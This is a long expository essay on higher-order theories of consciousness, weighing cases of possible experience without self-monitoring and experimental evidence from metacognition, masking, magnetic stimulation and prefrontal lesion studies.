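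Higher-order theorists answer this objection as they answer the rock problem, by denying that an explanation has to make self-monitoring without experience inconceivable. Someone who knows little chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, but this doesn't cast doubt on what water is made of. In *Theories of Consciousness*, Block argues that a biological theory does better on this point than higher-order or workspace theories. But people can also imagine a brain with any given biological process and no experience, so conceivability alone can't show that a biological theory does better.

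The comparison with water has a weakness. When people seem to imagine water without hydrogen, they may be imagining another clear liquid that looks like water. It is harder to say what else they could be imagining when they imagine the twin, because on many views anything that seems like pain to the person who has it is pain.

Weisberg and Rosenthal offer a different explanation of why the twin seems possible. People are almost never aware of their higher-order thoughts, so an experience seems simple and immediate. The thoughts may also leave out or distort details of sensory states, which would make those states seem impossible to describe or explain. If so, people would think that something was missing from the theory even if it were true. This is a good reason not to rely on the intuition, but it isn't evidence that the theory is complete, because people would have the same intuition if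 the theory were incomplete.

The twin would think that she was seeing red, so in Berger's sense it would seem to her that she was. Critics can agree that she has this thought and still deny that anything seems any way to her in the sense that matters. Higher-order theorists think "seems" has no further sense. The two sides disagreed about the dental patient for the same reason, and imagining the twin gives neither of them new evidence.

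## Can there be experience without self-monitoring?

The imaginary twin monitors her own states but has no experience. The opposite case, an experience that its subject doesn't monitor at all, would refute every theory on which monitoring is necessary for consciousness. Critics of higher-order theories have proposed candidates including animals, newborn babies and people absorbed in a task. Many of these probably involve no introspection. But higher-order theories require only an unconscious higher-order state for ordinary conscious perception, so a counterexample would have to lack that state too.

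### The spot and the page of print

Dretske thought that the woman who missed the difference between two patterns of spots had an experience that she was unaware of having. In *In Defense of H.O.T. Theory* (2017), Gennaro repeats a reply by William Seager, who doesn't hold a higher-order theory himself. Seager thought that Dretske had confused two claims:

1. Someone can have a conscious state without being aware of being in it.
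2. Someone can have a conscious state without being able to tell it from another, very similar one.

Higher-order theorists deny the first claim but can accept the second. The woman is aware of each experience but does not compare the two.

Fred Adams and Charlotte Shreve continue the dispute in *Reply to Gennaro* (2017) with an example that doesn't involve a comparison. They think that someone who glances at a page consciously experiences every word on it. As with the view of the city, the objection to higher-order theories is that this experience would require too many higher-order thoughts.

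Gennaro also replies that people experience less than they suppose. In an example he borrows from Dennett, a visitor enters a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. She seems to see hundreds of Marilyns, but she probably wouldn't notice if six or seven of the portraits showed a different blonde woman. By Gennaro's own distinction, though, she may still experience those portraits without noticing that they are different. So the dispute depends on how much visible detail people experience, the question Dretske takes up in *What We See*. Asking the visitor about a particular portrait won't settle it, because she will then look at that portrait.

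### Animals and infants

A thought such as "I am seeing red" seems to require a concept of seeing. Researchers disagree about whether even chimpanzees can think about experiences as such, so it seems unlikely that dogs or newborn babies can. Yet most people are sure that a dog with a broken leg feels pain. If they are right, and the dog can't represent its own pain, higher-order theories are false.

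One response is to question the intuition about the dog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on higher-order theories, people may believe that an animal's pain is conscious partly because when they imagine the pain, they imagine a conscious one. This might explain the belief, but it gives no reason to think the belief is false.

Most higher-order theorists prefer to argue that the required thoughts are simpler than critics suppose. Gennaro suggested in 1996 that an animal might think "this is different from that", where "this" and "that" refer to its experiences of red and green. But it is hard to say what would make this thought about the experiences and not just the colours. In 2004 he proposed that animals have a simple concept of seeing green. The Stanford entry replies that the simplest such concept means only that something green is in line with someone's eyes,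 which does not refer to a mental state. A concept that did would be harder to attribute to most animals.

Van Gulick thinks that animals don't need such concepts, because a perception can be represented implicitly by the way it connects with other states and with behaviour. It is hard to stop this account from including almost everything, because even a very simple creature's drinking carries information about its thirst.

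In *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness* (2025), Rosenthal tries to explain how higher-order thoughts could arise without language. An infant has to learn that the sight of its mother's face goes with the sound of her voice. Neither vision nor hearing alone can represent this connection, so Rosenthal concludes that the infant must represent it in a primitive thought. He takes the thought to be about the infant's sensations, which would make it a higher-order thought. Animals have to learn similar connections, so many would have such thoughts too.

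One objection is that the infant may connect the face with the voice, which are both in the world, without thinking about seeing or hearing. Rosenthal answers that the infant has access to faces and voices only through the sensations they produce. But a thought can depend on something without being about it, just as a photograph of a lake depends on the camera's lens but is not a picture of the lens. A robot could likewise learn which sounds go with which shapes without representing its camera or microphone.

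Rosenthal's account implies that animals and infants have conscious perceptions but no conscious thoughts. He thinks children become aware of their thoughts by learning that when they are disposed to say something, they can also say that they think it. A dog can't learn this, so it might consciously smell its owner's coat but only unconsciously expect him home.

Adams and Shreve also apply the argument from missing concepts to some adults. They claim that severely autistic people can't attribute mental states to themselves or others, although they plainly have experiences. Gennaro thinks this description of autism is mistaken, or at least highly exaggerated. The autistic child's explanation that he had remembered "six, eight" as "68" supports Gennaro, although that child may not have been severely autistic.

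### Monkeys that say nothing was there

Gennaro argues that many animals do have thoughts about minds. Rhesus monkeys seem to take account of what a competitor can see or hear. Scrub jays may return alone to move food that another bird watched them hide. But a first-order explanation is almost always available. The jays could be following the rule "move any food you hid with another bird nearby", without thinking about what the other bird saw. Rosenthal adds that great apes and some monkeys monitor their own cognition, and he considers this harder than having a higher-order thought because it involves an assessment. As with the monkeys' bets, though, a feeling of ease might guide an animal's choices without the animal representing its own uncertainty.

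Rosenthal proposes a different kind of test, based on an experiment that Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published in 1995. They studied three macaques that had blindsight in the right half of their visual field because surgeons had removed their left primary visual cortex. The monkeys had to touch the place on a screen where a stimulus had appeared. On some trials they could instead touch another place to indicate that nothing had appeared.

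When the stimulus was on the blind side, the monkeys chose the "nothing" option whenever they could. When they didn't have that option, they often touched the right place. This resembles human patients who deny seeing anything but guess correctly. When the stimulus was on the good side, the monkeys never chose "nothing". Rosenthal infers that they saw those stimuli consciously. A common worry about training animals to report what they see is that the report may be a conditioned response to an unconscious perception. Rosenthal thinks this experiment avoids that worry because the monkeys' trained response indicates that they did *not* consciously see something.

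But "nothing appeared" describes the screen, not the monkey's vision. A monkey could choose it because the signal from its blind side was too weak to count as a stimulus. In Fleming's simulation, a weak signal made a blank screen more likely than stripes, but still favoured one tilt if there were stripes. The same calculation could explain both of the monkeys' responses without higher-order thought.

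Rosenthal himself makes a similar argument against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who has suggested that conscious perception helps animals do things that unconscious perception doesn't. Rosenthal objects that unconscious perceptions usually involve weaker signals, so signal strength might explain the difference. It may also explain the macaques' results. The experiment is evidence that their vision resembles ours, in that damage produces the same odd pattern of denial and successful guessing, but it doesn't show that they monitor their perceptions.

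Behaviour alone may not show that an animal has experience either. In the 1960s, researchers at Cambridge studied Helen, a macaque without any primary visual cortex. After adjusting, she could walk around obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in midair. People with such damage don't consciously see anything in the affected area, so Rosenthal thinks it beyond serious question that Helen had no conscious vision. However, the only known person with total blindsight, called TN, avoids obstacles much less fluently than Helen did. Rosenthal suggests this is because TN had come to rely on conscious vision before his injury at 52. Helen's vision may also have been less like TN's than Rosenthal assumes.

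Most animals and all newborns probably lack deliberate introspection and an adult's concept of experience. But they would be counterexamples to higher-order theories only if they also lacked every simpler representation of their own states, and nobody has shown that they do. Higher-order theorists have not shown that most animals have such representations either.

### Absorbed in a task

In 2006 the neuroscientists Ilan Goldberg, Michal Harel and Rafael Malach tested whether perception needs an inner observer. According to Scientific American, they scanned the brains of nine people. The blogger Neurocritic describes the three tasks in *Lose Yourself* (2006):

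- In slow categorisation, participants saw a picture or heard a short piece of music every three seconds. They judged whether each picture showed an animal, or whether each piece included a trumpet.
- Fast categorisation was the same, but with a new picture or piece every second.
- In introspection, participants saw or heard the same things at the slow pace, but judged whether their own emotional reaction was strong or weak.

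Several frontal regions were more active during introspection than during slow categorisation, including the superior frontal gyrus, near the top of the brain. No part of the cortex was more active during slow categorisation than during introspection. Sensory and motor regions became more active when categorisation became faster. Activity in the superior frontal gyrus fell below its resting level during categorisation.

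Goldberg and colleagues concluded that self-related regions aren't needed for perceptual awareness. In a passage quoted in Innovations Report's *Watching the brain switch off 'self'*, they proposed that these regions instead let people reflect on their experiences, judge how much those experiences matter to them and report them to others. *Lost in Thought* (2006), an article from the researchers' own Weizmann Institute, goes further and suggests that people seem to need only local sensory systems when they "forget themselves".

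The study measured a difference in blood flow between judging a picture and judging one's own emotional reaction to it. This is good evidence that people can perceive things without assessing their feelings about them. Neurocritic considers this obvious, because few people could do both well at once. Higher-order theorists accept it too, since Rosenthal holds that conscious experience requires only an unconscious thought such as "I am seeing a horse", which is neither an emotional assessment nor introspection.

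A fall in brain activity below the resting level is also hard to interpret. People who lie in a scanner with nothing to do often think about themselves, so a fall may mean only that they stopped daydreaming. Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues note that thinking about oneself, thinking about other people, remembering one's past and introspecting all strongly activate the medial prefrontal cortex, so less activity there doesn't show which of these stopped.

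Some self-monitoring must have continued, because participants were pressing buttons. *Specifying the self* (2012) calls a process "self-specifying" if it implements a distinction between self and non-self, and separates such processes from the regions that become less active in demanding tasks. To control a finger, the brain has to keep track of which sensations its own movement caused. But this is monitoring of the body, and a higher-order theory requires monitoring of mental states.

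The results are more awkward for theorists who say where in the brain higher-order thoughts occur. If they occur in the frontal regions that Goldberg and colleagues identified, we would not expect those regions to become quiet while people consciously look at pictures. Gennaro thinks the thoughts may instead involve areas such as the posterior cingulate cortex and the temporoparietal junction. But *Specifying the self* lists these among the regions that consistently become less active during demanding tasks. Gennaro can reply that less active doesn't mean inactive, and that a simple unconscious thought may need little activity. That is possible, but it makes his proposal harder to test with brain scans.

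### Experience without a self

Some meditators and users of psychedelic drugs say their experience continued after their sense of self disappeared. In 2021 Alex Gamma and Thomas Metzinger published a survey of meditators' experiences of "pure awareness", based on about 1,400 usable questionnaires. They sorted the answers into twelve factors, one of which they called "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness". As this name suggests, a meditator can report awareness that seems aware of itself without seeming to belong to anyone, so losing the sense of being someone may not mean losing awareness of the experience.

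The philosopher Raphaël Millière separates these two things in *Self in Mind* (2019). Being conscious of one's experience is different from being conscious of oneself. He thinks people can be conscious of themselves in at least three ways:

- by thinking about themselves;
- by feeling sensations in a body that they experience as theirs;
- by perceiving things from a point of view where they seem to be located.

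Millière argues that in ordinary experience people are nearly always conscious of themselves in at least one of these ways, but that experience doesn't require it. He also thinks philosophers haven't adequately supported the claim that every experience includes consciousness of that experience, at least when they mean more than that there is something it is like to have the experience.

Suppose a woman takes a high dose of a psychedelic and afterwards describes a white light with no body, no location and nobody seeing it. If her description is accurate, she was not conscious of herself in any of Millière's three ways. This is a problem for philosophers who think every experience includes a conscious sense of self, but less of a problem for Rosenthal. On his theory, the thought "I am seeing a white light" would have been unconscious, and its "I" would only have to refer to whoever had the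 thought, not give her a feeling of being someone.

Her report also raises a problem about memory. If she remembers the experience because she was aware of it at the time, she was monitoring it. If she wasn't aware of it, it is hard to see how she can know what it was like. She might have stored only what she saw and inferred later that she had seen it, as someone who remembers a blue pot might. But then she would only be failing to remember any monitoring, which is different from remembering that there was none. People also fail to remember breathing during a film, so her memory would not be evidence that monitoring was absent.

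Researchers could reduce the problem of memory by asking people to signal during the experience. But a person who signals "no self now" is monitoring her state at that moment. So reports can show that a person had an experience without a sense of self, but they can't easily show that she had an experience without being aware of it.

### Thoughts that belong to someone else

In thought insertion, which can occur in schizophrenia, people say that some of the thoughts in their minds are not their own. People with somatoparaphrenia, usually after a stroke, deny that one of their limbs belongs to them. In depersonalisation, people feel detached from their own thoughts and sensations, as if watching them from outside. The Stanford entry presents these conditions as a possible problem for higher-order theories, because a person who has the thought "I am in this state" should presumably regard the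 state as her own.

Thought insertion, depersonalisation and the disowning of a limb are not clear cases of experience without monitoring. A man who complains that a thought was inserted into his mind is aware of the thought and can say what it is about. People with depersonalisation often watch their own minds closely, but they lack the usual feeling that a thought or sensation is theirs. A limb isn't a mental state, so a patient who disowns his arm may still recognise that he is the one who sees it.

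Thought insertion causes trouble for Rosenthal's claim about what a higher-order thought contains. He could say that the patient has the unconscious thought "I am thinking that I should leave", along with the conscious belief that someone else is doing the thinking. This is possible, since people can have conflicting beliefs, but the patient's reports don't support it. Rosenthal could instead drop the "I" and require only a thought such as "there is a thought about leaving". Then he would lose his reason for denying that Maria's awareness of her brother's jealousy, through a rewired scanner, would make the jealousy conscious.

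Rosenthal could respond by distinguishing a thought's author from its owner. The person's higher-order thought could be "this thought is occurring in me", which is about himself but doesn't imply that he is responsible for the thought he is having. This fits thought insertion reasonably well. For depersonalisation, Rosenthal has to add that a person can represent a feeling as her own even when it doesn't seem to be hers.

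### Can anything show that the unconscious thought is missing?

In each of these cases, a higher-order theorist can agree that introspection or a sense of self is absent but say that an unconscious higher-order state remains. Rosenthal needed higher-order thoughts to be unconscious to avoid a regress, long before researchers scanned people listening for trumpets, so this reply is not ad hoc. But it makes counterexamples very hard to find, since neither the person nor anyone else can tell whether the thought is there.

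The way researchers identify experience makes the problem worse. Rosenthal calls sincere verbal reports the "gold standard" for deciding whether a state is conscious, because they express the person's awareness of being in it. He rejects counting a perception as conscious whenever it lets someone distinguish stimuli better than chance, since blindsight would then count as conscious. He has good reasons for this, but if researchers accept only experiences that the person can report, every experience they accept will be one that the person could become aware of. A critic who counts perceptions as conscious without any report will easily find unmonitored experiences, but Rosenthal will deny that they were experiences.

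The theory can still make risky predictions if its supporters say more about the unconscious states. If the states require a concept of seeing, good evidence that newborns have visual experience but no such concept would count against the theory. If the states occur in a particular brain region, researchers can study what happens when that region is damaged or inactive. Rosenthal's claim that animals have conscious perceptions but no conscious thoughts is also risky in principle, although nobody has a way to check whether animals have conscious thoughts.

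Higher-order theorists often respond to awkward evidence by weakening these commitments, for example by allowing simpler concepts or more brain regions. Any one of these changes may be reasonable, but a theorist who requires only some unconscious representation, with some simple content, somewhere in the brain, makes few claims that an experiment could refute. First-order theorists have a similar problem when they say only that a conscious perception is "available" to thought. They do have a practical advantage, because experimenters can often measure whether a perception affects someone's choices but can't yet measure an unconscious thought about seeing.

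## Does experience change when only monitoring changes?

Nobody can yet measure an unconscious thought about seeing, but experimenters can try to change how someone monitors a perception without changing the perception itself. Suppose Maria looks at the same faint shape twice. Her visual system processes it equally well each time, but her brain monitors that processing differently. On a higher-order theory, the shape may be clear to her the first time and invisible the second. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, a first-order theorist, thinks experience arises when signals pass back and forth between visual areas. On his theory, if those signals are the same both times, the shape looks the same, and a change elsewhere in Maria's brain could alter only what she thinks or says about it.

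Experimenters can't check directly that Maria's visual system did equally well in two conditions, so they match her performance instead. People usually identify shapes better when they see them clearly, so an unmatched comparison would mix how well she identifies the shape with how clearly she sees it. If she identifies the shape equally often in both conditions but says she saw it more often in one, her accuracy can't explain the difference.

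### Measuring performance and confidence

Suppose that on each trial a diamond appears on one side of a screen and a square on the other, and Maria says where the diamond was. She answers "left" on 75 per cent of the trials when it was on the left, and on 25 per cent of the trials when it was on the right. Psychologists combine these figures into a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates her ability to tell the displays apart from any general preference for saying "left":

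d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.25) = 0.674 − (−0.674) ≈ 1.35

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who only guessed would have a d′ of 0.

After each answer, Maria also says whether she is confident. Meta-d′ measures how well her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the d′ that would produce her pattern of confidence if that confidence were based on all the information behind her answers. If meta-d′ is lower than d′, her confidence is not based on all of that information. Nicholson and colleagues divided meta-d′ by d′ when they compared autistic and non-autistic participants.

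On the usual bell-curve model, Maria's answers could stay exactly as accurate while her confidence varied like this:

| Maria's confidence | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | d′ | meta-d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all the information behind her answers | 50% | 19% | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Uses the same information, but she says "confident" more readily | 76% | 48% | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Uses only some of the information | 50% | 27% | 1.35 | 0.95 |
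| Has nothing to do with her accuracy | 50% | 50% | 1.35 | 0 |

If Maria says "confident" more readily, her level of confidence changes, but how well it predicts her accuracy does not. An experiment can affect either without affecting the other. Neither measures experience or, on Rosenthal's view, higher-order thoughts.

### Equal accuracy, unequal seeing

Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, flashed a shape and followed it with a mask, a second figure that makes the first harder to see. With this kind of mask, people identify the shape least accurately at intermediate delays, so the researchers could choose one shorter and one longer delay at which accuracy was equal. At the longer delay, however, people more often said they had seen the shape. Brain scans showed that this difference was associated with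 activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

FORRT's *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Brian Maniscalco and Lau repeated the behavioural result in 2016. Balsdon and Azzopardi also repeated the experiment, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, but the effect disappeared when they measured performance with a forced choice between two alternatives, which removes response bias. If Balsdon and Azzopardi are right, people at the longer delay were not more aware of the shape, even though the behavioural result has been replicated. Performance at the two delays only seemed to match because of how the original task measured it.

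Peters and Lau ran an experiment with a similar purpose in 2015. People saw two displays, one with faint stripes and one with none, judged the tilt in both, and then chose the judgement they were more confident about. If they could perceive stripes without any awareness of them, they should have judged the tilt of some stripes better than chance while choosing between the two judgements only at chance. Peters and Lau found no such stripes. Participants chose between the judgements about as well as an ideal observer could with the same signals.

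This result makes it harder to find healthy people in whom perception works while monitoring fails completely. It doesn't rule out smaller differences, or blindsight after brain damage. It is also a reason to be cautious about simple reports of seeing. The review *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* (2024) notes general agreement that asking people only whether they saw something produces too many false reports of "unseen".

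### Seeing stripes that aren't there

People also report seeing more than expected in places they aren't attending to. Odegaard, Chang and colleagues propose in *Inflation versus filling-in* (2018) that observers overestimate the quality of what reaches them from the edges of vision, which wouldn't require the brain to add any missing detail. Lau and other higher-order theorists see this "inflation" as evidence that monitoring can enrich experience beyond what the visual areas represent.

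Signal detection theory, the theory behind d′, shows how inflation could arise. Suppose faint stripes give Maria an average signal of 1 and a blank screen gives her an average of 0, and both signals vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. She says "stripes" whenever the signal is above 1.5, which happens on 31 per cent of trials with stripes and 7 per cent of blank ones. Now the stripes appear where she isn't attending, and the standard deviation doubles. The experimenter strengthens the stripes to compensate, until their average signal is 2. Her d′ is 1 in both places, because the difference between the averages has doubled along with the standard deviation. But if she keeps the same threshold, she reports stripes on 60 per cent of trials with stripes and 23 per cent of blank ones.

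*How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (2026) describes simulations by Winter and Peters in which inflation arises when an observer misjudges the noise in her own signals. It also reports that the same bias towards saying "yes" extends beyond the striped patterns usually used in laboratory experiments. Drivers in a simulator showed this kind of bias when judging the colour of pedestrians' clothing at places they weren't attending to.

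A higher-order theorist can say that Maria's monitoring has failed, because she should have raised her threshold for the noisier place. But her visual signals have changed as well. The stripes produce a signal of 2 instead of 1, and blank screens produce strong signals more often. A first-order theorist can say that these stronger signals alone give her more experience of stripes. Matching d′ therefore doesn't guarantee that the first-order states are the same, which is the method's greatest weakness. *How to get rich from inflation* concludes that several interpretations fit the published evidence and that the reasons for preferring any of them are weak.

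Recent tests also cast doubt on how far inflation extends. In a study described in a talk in the Vision Sciences Society's *Decision Making* (2025), Brian Odegaard and colleagues showed people stripes or noise across 80 degrees of the visual field. At unattended locations, people more often reported stripes that weren't there, even after the researchers told them about this bias and gave them feedback on every trial. But when the researchers matched performance at different distances from the centre, confidence fell towards the edge, where the theory had predicted overconfidence.

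Luhe Li and Michael Landy reported in the same session that people have a good idea of how imprecise their peripheral vision is. Participants marked where a blob had briefly appeared, then set a range around the mark. A narrower range earned more points, as long as it contained the blob. Participants widened the range as their errors grew, and a model that assumed accurate knowledge of their own noise predicted their choices better than a simple rule based on distance. So people can monitor peripheral signals well for one purpose and still report too many stripes. The false reports persisted after feedback, which suggests that they aren't just carelessness, but they could still reflect a habit of answering rather than an illusion, since people may be unable to correct either.

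### Magnets and meta-d′

A magnetic coil held against the head can briefly disrupt activity in the cortex beneath it. In 2010 Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues used one on the prefrontal cortex of 20 people, giving each side 300 pulses in 20 seconds. Participants located a diamond and a square and rated their view as clear or unclear. The researchers adjusted the contrast to keep participants right about 75 per cent of the time. Compared with sham stimulation, real stimulation lowered meta-d′ relative to d′ by about 0.4. The table shows a drop of that size, from 1.35 to 0.95, with Maria confident in 27 per cent of her wrong answers instead of 19 per cent.

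Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to repeat this with 90 people in five groups. Their control group received real stimulation at the top of the head, because people can easily tell sham stimulation from pulses that make their faces twitch. They also asked about confidence instead of clarity. After excluding 37 people, mostly because their scores were too extreme to analyse reliably, they found no sign of the effect. Relative to the control group, meta-d′ rose slightly in the prefrontal stimulation group, by 0.06.

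Bor and colleagues then tested another 27 people in repeated sessions on different days, and could analyse 17 of the participants. After prefrontal stimulation, meta-d′ fell by at least 0.4 in three of them and rose by at least that much in four. The combined data from the two experiments were about three times as likely if prefrontal stimulation had no effect as if it had the effect that Rounis reported.

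The dispute that followed was mainly about the excluded participants. In a block of 300 trials, someone who is right 75 per cent of the time makes about 75 errors. Being confident about one more error changes her z-value by 0.04 if she is already confident about 20, but by 0.28 if she is confident about only one. A single key press can therefore greatly change an extreme score. By Bor's criteria, 13 of Rounis's 20 participants had such scores in at least one block.

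When Bor and colleagues included the people they had excluded, one comparison did show a significant difference in meta-d′ between prefrontal and control stimulation. Eugene Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters argued in 2018 that this was a successful replication. Their simulations suggested that keeping people with extreme scores doesn't produce more false positives, so the exclusions had only made a real effect harder to find. Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) answered in *Response to Ruby et al* that a score that no longer reflects someone's metacognition should be excluded, whatever its effect on error rates. The difference also came more from an improvement in the control group than from a decline after prefrontal stimulation, and it disappeared when they calculated meta-d′ by either of two other methods.

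Bor and colleagues make the stronger case about the reanalysis, but their own null result is not strong evidence either. According to the power figures they quote from Ruby's team, Rounis's experiment had about a 31 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Bor's two experiments, after exclusions, had about 41 and 31 per cent. Individual scores were also unstable in the second experiment. Seven people had large changes after prefrontal stimulation, but six of those seven also had changes of more than 0.4 after stimulation at the top of the head, where the researchers expected none. Bor and colleagues stress that nobody showed the pattern Rounis would predict, but with scores this noisy, few people would have shown it even if Rounis was right.

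Later studies have not settled the matter. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* (2020) tested the same people on faces after stimulation of the lateral prefrontal cortex and after stimulation of a region that processes touch. It concluded that the prefrontal region supports metacognition. But Bor and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues in which prefrontal stimulation improved metacognition. *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness* (Martin, Lane and Hsu, 2022) called the stimulation evidence inconsistent and presented a plan for two further experiments.

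### Damaged brains and trained brains

Damage to the prefrontal cortex can have longer-lasting effects than a few minutes of stimulation. In 2009 Antoine Del Cul and colleagues showed patients with such damage digits followed by a mask. The patients needed a longer delay before the mask than healthy people did to report seeing the digit. They were also somewhat worse at identifying it, but the damage affected their reports more than their accuracy. This fits both a higher-order theory on which the prefrontal cortex monitors perception and workspace theory, on which it plays a large role in broadcasting information.

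In 2014 Stephen Fleming and colleagues studied seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. These patients were worse than patients with temporal lobe damage at judging whether their visual decisions were right, but no worse at judging their memories. For such a small study, this is good evidence that the region contributes to visual metacognition, but it is weaker evidence about experience. If the damage had removed higher-order thoughts about seeing, Rosenthal's theory would predict something like blindsight, which is a much more severe problem than less accurate confidence.

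In a 2016 study, Aurelio Cortese and colleagues changed people's confidence without damaging or stimulating the brain. They first found patterns of activity in frontal and parietal regions that went with high or low confidence in judgements about moving dots. Ten people then lay in a scanner and tried to make a disc on a screen grow, without being told that its size depended on how closely their brain activity matched one of these patterns. Training on the high-confidence pattern raised their later confidence in judging the dots, and training on the low-confidence pattern tended to lower it, but neither changed their accuracy.

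In another talk at the 2025 vision meeting, Tarryn Balsdon and colleagues described a simpler method. They gave 100 people a long run of easy or difficult judgements about numbers and colours, then asked them to judge the tilt of stripes and choose which of two judgements was more likely to be right. The earlier run changed how well people's choices tracked their accuracy, but not how accurately they judged the tilt.

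These two experiments come closest to changing monitoring alone. Both clearly changed how people judged their own performance without changing the performance itself. But the researchers measured confidence, and someone can become surer about which way the dots are moving without the dots looking any different. The experiments would support a higher-order theory only if the dots or stripes also looked clearer, which confidence ratings can't show.

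### Does experience need the prefrontal cortex?

Critics of prefrontal theories point to people who seem to still have experiences after losing much of their prefrontal cortex. In 2017 Melanie Boly and colleagues described patients with extensive damage to both frontal lobes, some of it from surgery, who were still awake, talked and showed no obvious loss of visual experience. If experience required monitoring in the prefrontal cortex, one might expect these patients to have no visual experience.

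They also cite experiments in which people don't have to report what they see. If each eye sees a different picture, a person's experience switches back and forth between the two. Researchers can often tell which picture someone is seeing from reflexive eye movements. Bor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Stefan Frässle and colleagues compared switches that people reported with switches inferred only from these movements. Prefrontal activity was much weaker when nobody had to report anything. Jan Brascamp and colleagues arranged the pictures so that people couldn't notice the switches, and detected no prefrontal activity accompanying them. However, a higher-order theorist can reasonably ask whether a switch that nobody can notice is a change in experience.

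Odegaard, Robert Knight and Lau replied to Boly's arguments in 2017. Surgery and injury rarely destroy the whole prefrontal cortex, and the remaining parts may take over the work of the missing ones. A patient who chats normally may also have deficits like those of Del Cul's patients, which show up only in careful tests. Brain scans, meanwhile, average over huge numbers of neurons. In the monkey experiment that Fleming cites, some prefrontal neurons were active when a shape was present and others when it was absent. If the two groups were equally active, the average might stay the same when the shape appeared, and a scan would miss the change.

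Evidence from direct electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex is mixed. In a case published in 2000, stimulating one patient's prefrontal cortex made him see faces that weren't there. This is hard to explain if the region only helps people report what they already see, although the current might also have affected connected visual areas. Omri Raccah, Ned Block and Kieran Fox reviewed many such procedures in 2021 and found that stimulating most parts of the prefrontal cortex rarely changes what people perceive. They took this as evidence against prefrontal theories, since stimulating visual areas often produces flashes, colours or distortions. A defender can answer that a crude electrical pulse is unlikely to reproduce a finely scattered pattern of activity, but then stimulation could hardly ever count against the theory.

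None of this can refute higher-order theories in general, because the transitivity principle doesn't specify where in the brain higher-order representations occur. The psychologist Axel Cleeremans, who defends a higher-order theory, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the higher-order representation is "probably located in frontal cortex, though nobody is certain". Gennaro places much of it further back. The evidence does challenge particular combinations of theory and location. It is harder to explain if prefrontal cortex duplicates every detail of a visual experience than if it only marks the visual signal as reliable.

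*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace* (2025) reports that prefrontal cortex carried only limited information about some features of what people consciously saw. This is further evidence against a richly detailed prefrontal copy of experience, which should have carried that information. The experiments were a large joint project between supporters of two other theories, and tested those theories: workspace theory and integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts causally affect one another. *An embarrassment of richnesses* (2024) likewise argues that the prefrontal cortex doesn't determine the content of experience, and denies that inflation shows experience to be sparse. People who report stripes that aren't there may really experience stripes, wrongly, in which case their experience has different content rather than less content.

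In *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, Lau and Brown turn the argument from brain damage against first-order theories. People who lose their sight sometimes have vivid visual hallucinations, known as Charles Bonnet syndrome, and in rare cases the cause is damage to the visual cortex. Lau and Brown think these patients may have experiences without the first-order states that would normally produce them. This is most serious for theories on which experience requires signals to return to the damaged area. But other visual areas usually survive, and a first-order theorist can say that activity there produces the hallucinations.

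### Rivals designing experiments together

Researchers on both sides have begun to agree in advance on which results would count against their theories. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2025) describes a project testing Lamme's first-order theory against Lau's and Brown's higher-order theories. In one experiment, researchers match people's performance and test whether activity in their visual cortex still follows the experience they report, especially the colour they seem to see at the edge of vision. If experience there is richer than the visual signals, that would count against first-order theories.

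Block, a member of the project who opposes higher-order theories, says the behavioural results show inflation at the edge of vision. The project's director, Biyu He, described these early results as "weakly supporting" higher-order theory but not conclusive. She expected the best evidence to come from brain imaging, which was still under way in February 2025. Until researchers can compare the reports with the visual signals, Block can accept that people see more colour than expected and suggest that the visual cortex supplies the extra colour.

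The other experiment concerns change blindness. Higher-order theorists tend to think that people miss changes because they experience little detail. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026), first-order theorists often say that people experience the detail but fail to remember the earlier picture or compare it with the later one. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024), a side study from the project, found evidence against the idea that people simply fail to compare. People did form more than one memory of a slowly changing picture, but the detailed memories were too short-lived, and the longer-lasting ones too coarse, for a comparison to reveal the change. This result fits the view that people experience little detail, but also the view that they experience a lot and quickly forget it. The main experiment will test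 whether prefrontal activity tracks conscious perception once researchers control for what people do with a perception afterwards.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS* (2025) describes a second project, which tests higher-order theories against one another. One of its three planned experiments uses the effect of prolonged looking on later perception to test whether higher-order states contain all the detail of an experience or only track the strength or reliability of a detailed first-order state. Another compares perception with imagination, much as Ekhlasi and colleagues did.

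None of the experiments so far separates a change in experience from a change in confidence or report. Measures that don't rely on deliberate report don't solve this by themselves. At the 2025 vision meeting, Hanbei Zhou and colleagues showed that people hold down a response key longer when they are less confident. The duration might reveal the confidence of infants or animals, who can't give ratings, but it would still measure confidence rather than experience. Reflexive eye movements can show which of two pictures someone's visual system favours, but researchers trust them as a sign of experience because they usually match what people report.

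The third ETHOS experiment most directly addresses whether a higher-order state could change experience by itself. Researchers plan to use hypnosis to make a red apple seem green. If hypnotised people describe a green apple while their visual areas still represent red, that would be the kind of mismatch that theories like Rosenthal's predict. But Lamme could reply that the people still experience red and that hypnosis has changed only what they believe and say. If their visual areas represent green instead, Lamme could explain the green experience without any higher-order state.
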